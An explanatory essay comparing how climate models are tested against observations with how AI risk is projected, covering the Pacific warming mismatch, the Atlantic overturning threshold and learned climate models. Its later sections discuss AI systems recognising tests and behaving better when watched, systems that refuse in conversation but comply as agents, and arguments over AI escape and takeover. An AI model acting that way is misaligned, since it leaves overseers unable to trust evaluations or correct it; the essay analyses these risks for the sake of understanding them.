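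### Where energy balance helps, and where it doesn't

Global average temperature is the easiest part of the climate to project because it depends mainly on how much energy the whole planet gains and loses. A regional projection also has to get right how winds and currents move heat from one place to another. These movements cancel out when added up over the whole globe.

Rainfall projections show the same divide. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so modellers can project heavier downpours across much of the world without predicting the path of each storm. Whether a particular region becomes wetter or drier depends much more on changes in the winds.

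*Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reviews how well models have performed as the effects of climate change have become easier to measure. *Confronting climate models with observations*, a summary by NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, reports that models captured rising temperatures and heavier downpours. It lists temperature and circulation in the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean among their main failures.

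Some regional projections have succeeded. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator* (2025) notes that climate models predicted the faster warming of land, and predicted the faster warming of the Arctic decades before anyone observed it. Both have fairly simple physical causes, such as the loss of reflective ice. But the models did not capture the recent drying of the south-western United States, and neither did two newer models that replace hand-written formulas with machine-learned ones.

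### The wrong pattern in the Pacific

The mismatch in the tropical Pacific is the most serious of these failures because it also affects global temperature. *New Generation of Climate Models Sheds First Light on Long-Standing Pacific Puzzle* (idw, 2026), a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, reports that the eastern tropical Pacific and the Pacific part of the Southern Ocean have cooled over the past 45 years. Most models simulate warming across the whole tropical Pacific, usually stronger in the east than in the west. The temperature contrast between the warm west and the cooler east has increased over four decades, but fewer than 1% of simulations from the latest generation of models reproduce this increase.

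The models may be right about greenhouse gases, and the real ocean may have gone through an unusual natural fluctuation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scientist initially thinks the models are equally likely to respond correctly or wrongly, and gives the observed trend a 1% chance if they respond correctly and a 20% chance if they don't. Seeing the trend then raises the probability of a faulty response from 50% to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%. That figure is too high if the scientist picked the Pacific because it looked odd, since checking a hundred regions would turn up about one such mismatch by chance.

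The mismatch has persisted, which makes chance a less convincing explanation. *Persistent Discrepancies between Observed and Modeled Trends in the Tropical Pacific Ocean* (Seager, Henderson and Cane, 2022) compares several measures of the pattern in observations and models, including subsurface temperatures. Seager says in Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *A Climate Change Signal in the Tropical Pacific* that the discrepancy has lasted 27 years and grown. The research described there separates a natural oscillation from a steady trend that began in the mid-1950s, and attributes the trend to rising carbon dioxide.

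If that is correct, the models have the response wrong. US CLIVAR's *Why tropical Pacific subsurface cooling doesn't surface in climate models* describes a possible cause. Jiang and colleagues found that models fail to reproduce the cooling observed below the surface. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Researchers Identify Three Phases of Climate Change in the Tropical Pacific* suggests that both sides could be partly right. In experiments with one model, random fluctuations dominated at first, then the tropical Pacific warmed more slowly than its surroundings, and finally the east warmed more than the west. CMIP models might therefore project the long-run pattern correctly but still be wrong about the decades that people are now planning for.

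The effect on global temperature could be large. A cool eastern Pacific favours low clouds that reflect sunlight, which limits warming. If this temporarily adds 0.5 W/m² per degree to a feedback strength of 1.3, while the deep ocean takes up another 0.8, a forcing of 3.9 W/m² would warm the planet by 3.9/2.6, or 1.5 degrees. If the pattern then changed and the extra 0.5 disappeared, warming would rise to 3.9/2.1, or about 1.9 degrees, without further emissions.

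### The heat of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 the global average temperature broke the previous record by a wide margin, and forecasts made at the start of that year were typically about 0.2 degrees too low. The following year was warmer still, at about 1.5 degrees above the late nineteenth century. An El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, contributed to both records, but it began only in mid-2023, and such events usually affect global temperature most in the year after they begin.

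CMIP models are not designed to forecast individual years. El Niños occur at different times in each run, so only longer trends can be compared with measurements. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* considers trends over 15, 25 and 56 years, all ending in 2025, and treats 15 years as the shortest reasonable period. Even a 15-year trend is sensitive to one hot year, since a final year that is 0.2 degrees too warm raises it by 0.05 degrees per decade, compared with 0.004 for a 56-year trend.

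Another worrying mismatch is in the planet's energy imbalance, which satellites show has grown quickly. Live Science's *Earth's energy imbalance is much more extreme than climate models show* describes a comparison by Yukimoto and colleagues, who used 15 climate models to reconstruct the imbalance from 2001 to 2024. The models generally show an increase, but at different rates, and none matches the satellite record exactly. Even when researchers supply models with observed sea-surface temperatures, as in AMIP, the imbalance tends to grow too slowly.

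One explanation is that the models received the wrong forcing. CMIP6's historical inputs ended in 2014, so later years relied on scenarios. Air pollution from China and ships has since fallen quickly, and cleaner air reflects less sunlight. Another explanation is that clouds are shrinking in response to warming more than models simulate, which would mean a weaker feedback strength and more warming to come. Hausfather and colleagues also asked whether the forcing or the model's response was wrong in the 1988 projection, but the question is harder to answer for recent years because nobody has measured the forcing from pollution precisely enough. Natural variability probably contributed too, since jumps like that of 2023 do occur in model runs, though rarely.

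### A current that could stop

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm, salty water north near the surface. The water cools, becomes denser, sinks and returns south at depth. Rain and melting ice add fresh water, which makes the surface water lighter and slows the sinking. A slower current then brings less salt from the south, which makes the northern water lighter still. Scientists worry that this feedback could stop much of the circulation.

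The oceanographer Henry Stommel described such a threshold with a very simple model in 1961. In a version of it with round numbers, the current has a strength of 1 when nobody adds fresh water. Any added fresh water dilutes a slow current more than a fast one, so

strength = 1 − (fresh water added / strength)

This equation has a steady solution only when the added fresh water is 0.25 or less. The last column of the table gives the projection from a straight line through the first two rows.

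| Fresh water added | Strength of the current | Straight-line projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 0.26 | Collapse | 0.71 |

An analyst who checked the straight line against every measurement up to 0.20 would have found only small errors, yet the line is useless at 0.26. For the same reason, decades of accurate projections of gradual warming provide little assurance about a threshold that the climate has not yet reached.

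Large climate models include much more than this equation, and they disagree about how much the circulation will weaken. In CMIP6 models, the projected weakening by 2100 under very high emissions ranged from roughly a sixth to more than half. Most of these models left out meltwater from Greenland's ice, and some scientists think errors in simulated salt make the circulation too stable in many of them. In 2021 the IPCC judged it very likely that the circulation would weaken this century, but had only medium confidence that it would not collapse abruptly before 2100.

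In research published in 2025, 34 models were run under extreme greenhouse-gas levels or large inflows of fresh water. The Atlantic overturning circulation weakened but never stopped completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. In CMIP6 runs that continue beyond 2100, also analyzed in 2025 research, the deep, northern part of the circulation shut down in every model with high emissions. These findings are largely compatible, since a weak, shallow current can survive after the deep sinking has stopped. Even with that remaining current, northern Europe would lose much of the heat the ocean now delivers.

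Observations can't yet settle the disagreement. Scientists have measured the current continuously across the Atlantic only since 2004, which is too short a time to separate a lasting decline from natural swings. Kageyama and colleagues point out that the climate changed abruptly in the distant past, within decades to centuries. But the clearest examples happened during ice ages, when large ice sheets surrounded the North Atlantic, so they don't establish how close today's circulation is to its threshold.

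## Where do the differences in the underlying physics break the analogy?

Climate models do best on quantities that conservation of energy constrains, such as global average temperature. AI risk assessors have no comparable law, so they have less to rely on when they project how an AI system will behave in an untested regime. This is the largest of several differences between the two subjects, though a few of the others make AI easier to study.

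### Laws that hold in any climate

In a physics-based climate model, energy that leaves one grid cell must arrive in another or escape to space, whether the simulated year is 1900 or 2100. Modellers can therefore check a simulation of a much warmer planet without any measurements of one. For example, *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) examines SHiELD, an atmosphere model developed at GFDL. The model's atmosphere gains about 1.1 W/m² of heat that its known sources don't account for. This error is about the same at one, two and four times a recent level of carbon dioxide, so Clark and colleagues could allow for it in all three climates.

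Conservation laws rule out many wrong answers, but they don't determine how much cloud a warmer planet will have, so models that conserve energy still give different estimates of climate sensitivity.

No known law constrains the goals or behaviour of an AI system the way conservation laws constrain the climate. Honesty and caution, for example, don't have to stay constant when a developer makes a system more capable or gives it more tools. A system could refuse dangerous requests in conversation but carry them out when it works as an agent, and no known law would rule this out. An analyst projecting a system's behaviour therefore relies mainly on the pattern in past data, with little other reason to expect that pattern to continue.

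### Eight learned climate models in a warmer world

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a climate model relies mostly on past data. It compared eight atmosphere models from six groups, all of which replace some or all of the usual equations with neural networks, the technology behind today's AI systems. The experiment followed the design of AMIP, with observed sea-surface temperatures as an input.

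The networks could learn only from the 1979 to 2014 portion of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines measurements with a weather model. The organisers kept 2015 to 2024 for testing. They also withheld carbon dioxide levels, because a network can infer the date from a steadily rising number and memorise when events such as El Niños happened. Each group ran its model five times over the whole period. The organisers also asked for runs with the sea surface 2 or 4 degrees warmer everywhere.

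The models simulated the past well. Most came closer to ERA5's average climate than CM4 did, a physics-based model from GFDL, and most also reproduced the effects of El Niño slightly better. The comparison favours them somewhat, because they were trained on ERA5 and GFDL had not tuned CM4 to match it.

Their results diverged when the sea was warmer. According to both physical theory and conventional models, land should then warm more than the sea, as it does in CM4.

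| Model | Design | Warming of 2015–2024 | Response to a warmer sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM (two versions) | Physical core with learned parts | Captured fairly well | Close to CM4 |
| DLESyM | Learned | Captured fairly well | Close to CM4 |
| ArchesWeather (two versions) | Learned | Captured fairly well | Warmed, but without extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Learned | Underestimated | Land cooled |
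| cBottle-1.3 | Learned | Underestimated | Land cooled |
| MD-1.5 | Learned | Underestimated | Land cooled |

Checking the models against their training years would not have identified the ones that failed. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) lists each model's average temperature error for those years. ACE2.1-ERA5 and cBottle-1.3 were each off by 0.09 degrees, while DLESyM, which later responded well to the warmer sea, was off by 0.19.

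The ten test years gave a better hint, since the three models that cooled the land had also underestimated the recent warming. This could be a coincidence, because three of the six groups failed each test, and two random choices of three groups would match one time in 20. But it suggests that testing a model slightly outside its training data can give some warning of failure further outside it.

Henn and colleagues could compare the results only with physics-based models and theory, because nobody has observed a world in which the whole sea surface is 4 degrees warmer. They expected large errors in this test, and they note that a model that fails it may still be useful for the present climate. The models were still being developed when they were tested. DLESyM did not fully follow the rules, because its training data, which ran from 1983 to mid-2016, included 18 months of the test period.

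The cause of the failures is uncertain. One possible cause is how each model filled in sea temperatures over land, where there are none. Several groups used a value that stayed the same when the sea warmed, which might have falsely signaled to the network that the land had not warmed. But ArchesWeather used a constant value and still simulated warming over land, while ACE2.1-ERA5 needed no filling and simulated cooling. Henn and colleagues conclude that other factors, such as the design of the network, must also matter. A physical core may have helped NeuralGCM, but DLESyM did well without one, and one hybrid model is not enough to show how much the physics contributed.

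Landsberg and colleagues also compared the variation among five learned models with that among five physics-based ones. In the training years, the learned models differed much less in land temperature, with a variance of 0.73 square degrees against 2.18. When the sea was 2 degrees warmer, the variance among the learned models rose to 1.42, even though the analysis left out two of the three in which the land had cooled. In checks that included removing one model at a time, this variance fell as low as 0.78, so much of the increase may come from a single model.

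The learned models agreed closely at first, at least partly because all were trained to reproduce ERA5. Risk models fitted to the same AI incident records could agree for the same reason.

### What cured one of the failures

Clark and colleagues, who work on the ACE family of models, fixed the land-cooling fault in a related version of ACE that did receive carbon dioxide levels. In that version's training data, the sea had warmed as carbon dioxide rose, so the network could not learn their separate effects. When researchers held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level and let the sea warm as observed, the simulated air near the surface warmed by only about 0.3 degrees between 1980 and 2020, because the network's output depended too much on carbon dioxide and too little on the sea.

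To separate the two, Clark and colleagues ran SHiELD nine times for five years each. The sea warmed by one degree a year in every run, while carbon dioxide jumped to a new random level every 30 days. They then trained a new version of ACE on these runs together with more conventional ones. When the sea was 4 degrees warmer, its pattern of warming differed from SHiELD's by a root-mean-square error of only 0.22 degrees.

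Forcing the network to conserve energy made no clear difference to the result for the warmer sea. In a second test, an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide, this constraint helped somewhat when the network had not been trained on the new runs, but not enough to match SHiELD. Once trained on them, the network roughly conserved energy even without the constraint.

Varied training data therefore helped more than a built-in conservation law. But the data came from a physics-based model, so the network still learned from the physics indirectly. AI risk assessors have no trusted simulator of future AI systems that could supply such data. They can experiment on existing systems, but this is useful only if the untested regime resembles them.

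A case can also be new to a model but still fall within the range of its training data. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) makes this distinction for a learned ocean model, which captured regional features of how upper-ocean temperature differed 6,000 years ago. The model had not seen that climate before, but it was within the range of its training conditions. An AI system that answers new questions of a familiar kind is in a similar position, but one that gains a new kind of access may not be.

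### Partial constraints on neural networks

The best reply to the objection that neural networks lack conservation laws is that they follow some laws of their own. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) argues that a mathematical theory of how networks learn is emerging, and some of that theory's results are conservation laws.

The simplest example is a network that multiplies its input by one number, *a*, and then by another, *b*. Training adjusts both numbers to reduce the error. Each small step changes *a* in proportion to *b*, and *b* in the same proportion to *a*, so *a*² and *b*² change by the same amount and *a*² − *b*² stays constant. If the numbers start at 4 and 1, the difference is 15. If training then raises their product from 4 to 56, they must end at 8 and 7, because 64 − 49 is also 15. Larger networks have similar conserved quantities.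 Ordinary training takes bigger and noisier steps, so these quantities drift slightly, but in predictable ways.

Such a law is exact but does not describe what the network has learned. It would apply equally to a network that learns to answer honestly and to one that learns to deceive. Simon and colleagues compare their theory to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They place their theory farthest from psychology, which matters most for risk.

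Some of the theory's results do help with extrapolation. The best size for each training step usually changes with the size of the network, but theorists have worked out how to set up networks so that the best step size for a small one stays nearly the best for a much larger one. Developers can then tune the step size on a small network, which takes less compute, and use it for the large one. The theory strictly concerns infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well in practice.

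Scaling laws, the regular fall in training loss as systems grow, have less theory behind them. Simon and colleagues report that no theory can yet reliably use the data and the network's design to predict how steeply the loss will fall. They point out that many laws of physics, including Kepler's laws of planetary motion, also began as unexplained patterns. But until someone explains a pattern, it is hard to know where it will stop holding.

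Physical limits can also bound a risk model. If one copy of an AI system needs eight chips and a company has 80,000, the company can run at most 10,000 copies at once, however capable the system becomes. This limits the scale of an attack from that company's computers, but not what each copy would do.

### One slow forcing and many fast ones

Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, instruments measure it precisely, and its concentration rises by less than 1% a year. Climate scientists therefore know fairly accurately how much extra heat it traps, and they have years to notice a change in its growth.

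AI progress has no such measure. The computing power used in training comes closest, but developers also change the training methods, the data, the tools and the time a system spends reasoning. A new training method can make a system more capable without extra computing power.

Because these causes have mostly advanced together, past data do little to separate their effects. METR's time-horizon trend, for example, uses an AI system's release date as a proxy for all these causes. AIMIP's organisers withheld carbon dioxide partly to avoid this kind of substitution.

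AI systems also do some of the research that leads to their successors. Warming reinforces itself in a similar but weaker way, since warmer soils release more carbon. The invented example below compares two cases. In one, every generation of AI systems takes 12 months to develop. In the other, the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before.

| Months elapsed | Generations completed at a steady pace | Generations completed if each takes 20% less time |
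|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 3 | 4 |
| 48 | 4 | 7 |
| 54 | 4 | 10 |

After two years, an observer who counted generations would see no difference. After four and a half years, one path has produced more than twice as many as the other. The faster path can't continue indefinitely, because its formula implies an infinite number of generations by month 60. A shortage of chips or slow experiments would limit it before then, but the early data don't show when.

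The contrast with climate is easy to overstate. Clark and colleagues note that methane, nitrous oxide and aerosols also influence the climate and can vary independently of carbon dioxide. Uncertainty about aerosol forcing has hidden errors in climate models for decades. Climate scientists manage this with conditional projections, and AI risk assessors can likewise condition their projections on stated paths for computing power or time horizons.

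Developers could also separate the causes by experiment, much as Clark and colleagues did with sea temperature and carbon dioxide. They could train small AI systems, vary the computing power and the training method independently, and measure the effect of each. The results might not hold for much larger systems, and they couldn't cover training methods that nobody has invented yet.

Conditional projections work less well if AI systems greatly speed up research, because a system's abilities then affect how quickly the next system arrives. The risk assessor would have to include this effect in the projection instead of treating AI progress as an outside input.

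### A subject that may react to the test

The atmosphere behaves the same whether or not a satellite is measuring it. But Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that AI systems sometimes recognise when someone is testing them, and that this can change how they behave.

This can distort a trend as well as a single result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but in only 0.1% of the tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.29%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 99% of tests, they will measure 0.12%. The measured rate will have more than halved, although the successor is no safer in real use. A faulty thermometer can also mislead climate scientists, but its error wouldn't be larger on a planet that was more sensitive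 to carbon dioxide.

People react to climate projections, for instance by cutting emissions. That changes the forcing, but the atmosphere still responds to a given forcing in the same way, so scientists can still test that response.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic, as OpenAI did when it replayed real conversations. They can also report how often a system appears to recognise a test, so readers can judge how much to trust the results.

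More realistic tests may still not give AI systems a real opportunity to do harm. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a forum post, includes the argument that AI systems might not try to escape or take over unless they knew they could succeed. If so, good behaviour from a system with no chance of success is little evidence of how a system would behave if it had one.

### One event instead of an average

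Climate scientists can project an average more reliably than a single storm because errors for individual days and places partly cancel. An AI catastrophe might result from one decision by one system, and an error in predicting that decision would not be averaged out.

Two AI systems with the same average failure rate can therefore pose very different risks. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a system. If each copy independently has a 0.1% chance of failing on any day, about one will fail daily, and the company will soon notice and look for the cause. If instead all the copies share a flaw that some condition triggers once in 1,000 days, the average is still one failure a day. But the company will probably see no failures for months or years, until all 1,000 copies fail at once.

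Even a very long record of normal behaviour may not reveal such a flaw. Clark and colleagues ran their new version of ACE for 1,000 simulated years in each of four climates, with constant carbon dioxide. It was stable in three. In the fourth, for reasons they don't yet know, a disturbance began high in the atmosphere in year 506, and the air near the surface warmed by 1.6 degrees in about eight years.

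Engineers in other fields estimate the risk of catastrophes that haven't happened. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which broke a severe reactor accident into smaller failures, such as a faulty valve or an operator's mistake, and combined their probabilities. Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale use of this approach for a complex engineered system. But they warn that the method assumes engineers can identify in advance most of the ways a system can fail. General-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings, their reasoning is hard to inspect, and they can fail in ways that hide the error.

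Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the first AI system able to overpower humanity will differ in kind from every system tested before it. Developers can correct a weaker system after it fails, but if this one failed, nobody would be able to try again.

They argue that training rewards or discourages only the choices a system faces during training, but a very powerful system would later face choices that never came up. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a critical review, quotes one of their examples, in which AI systems replace people with puppets. Training could not have discouraged this, because it was never an option there. A system might therefore follow instructions throughout training and then pursue one of many aims that nobody anticipated, most of them incompatible with human survival.

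According to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, another essay on the book, Yudkowsky and Soares are very confident that any developer using current or foreseeable methods would cause human extinction. They call for an immediate worldwide halt to large-scale AI development, enforced by treaties and by monitoring computing hardware.

The critical review grants the argument some force but says it doesn't justify so much confidence. It describes a more hopeful route in which people first build a successor to human researchers that reliably pursues the aims its developers intended, and that successor then solves the remaining problems. People would not have to make the most powerful system safe by themselves, but they would have to be right about the successor's aims. Others reply that developers can add the missing choices to training and testing by staging apparent chances to seize power. This works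 only if the system mistakes them for real ones.

Many critics also expect each AI system to be only a little more capable than the last. If so, dangerous tendencies should appear first in systems too weak to do great harm, and developers could correct them. Recent experience gives this some support, since developers have often found and fixed misbehaviour after a release, but new systems still surprise them. If each release had a 5% chance of producing a surprise that developers failed to correct, and any such surprise were fatal, the risk over ten releases would be about 40%.

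Gradual improvement can still have abrupt consequences, as the threshold in Stommel's model of the Atlantic illustrates. The disagreement is largely about whether people will have enough time to fix the problem after AI systems become capable enough to reveal it but before the systems can prevent the fix.

Another objection, from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, is that Yudkowsky and Soares present no "testable theory that can be falsified with data". The three have a stake in the dispute, since they run Mechanize, an AI company, and say that their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. Their objection is a good reason to doubt a claim of near-certainty, but it doesn't show that the risk is small, because a claim about an untested regime can be true before anyone can test it.

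Parts of the argument can be tested now, such as whether behaviour learned in one range of conditions carries over to another. AIMIP provides a little evidence on this, since half the groups' models produced implausible results in conditions outside their training data. But networks that simulate weather have no goals, so this evidence can't settle what an AI system would do with new power.

More successful tests may do little to settle the disagreement, because it is about structure. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that the first critical case will resemble earlier tests, in which case the risk of disaster is 1%. If the case differs in kind, the risk is 50%. The total risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9%. If further tests of the familiar kind cut the 1% to 0.1%, the total falls only to 5.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares would replace the 90% with a figure near zero, and their critics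 would lower the 50%. Tests of the familiar kind provide little evidence about either figure.

### What AI researchers can do that climate scientists can't

AI researchers have much better opportunities for experiment than climate scientists do. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every adjustable number in a network, every signal that passes through it and every change that training makes. They consider complexity the main obstacle to understanding networks. Climate scientists, by contrast, have only sparse measurements of the deep ocean.

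AI researchers can also rerun the same system from the same starting point, which climate scientists can do only inside a model. Suppose researchers give an AI system the same 5,000 tasks twice, once with a safeguard and once without. If it misbehaves 50 times with the safeguard and 100 times without, the difference is about four times what chance would typically produce.

When a network fails, researchers can change one thing at a time to find the cause. Clark and colleagues trained ACE with and without the new SHiELD runs, and with and without the energy rule. They trained each of the four combinations twice, from different random starting values, to distinguish real effects from chance differences in training. Training eight versions of the largest AI systems would be extremely expensive, and results from small systems may not apply to them.

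Researchers can also alter a trained network, for example by switching off a component and watching what changes. They have identified some of the internal mechanisms behind particular behaviours this way. Simon and colleagues describe the field as still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement. Its methods often assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal signals, or that a behaviour depends on only a few components. Nobody has established exactly when these assumptions hold.

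Findings about one network may apply to others, because networks trained separately often develop similar internal representations. The similarity appears to grow as networks become larger and more capable, though it depends on how researchers measure it. If it is real, a method for detecting deception in one AI system might also work on competing systems. But the same similarity could give them the same flaws, so one company's system would be a poor safeguard against another's.

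Most of these advantages are available only to people who have the system's internal files. Anyone can analyse the output in the CMIP archive, but outside researchers can often only send questions to a company's AI system and read its answers. They can repeat a test, but can't inspect the network or retrain it unless the company gives them access.

Experiments also cover only systems that already exist and conditions that researchers can create safely. Researchers can let an AI system attack a sealed copy of a computer network repeatedly and restore the copy after each attempt. If the system attacked real hospitals or power stations after release, the developer could restore an earlier version of the software, but this would not undo the harm.
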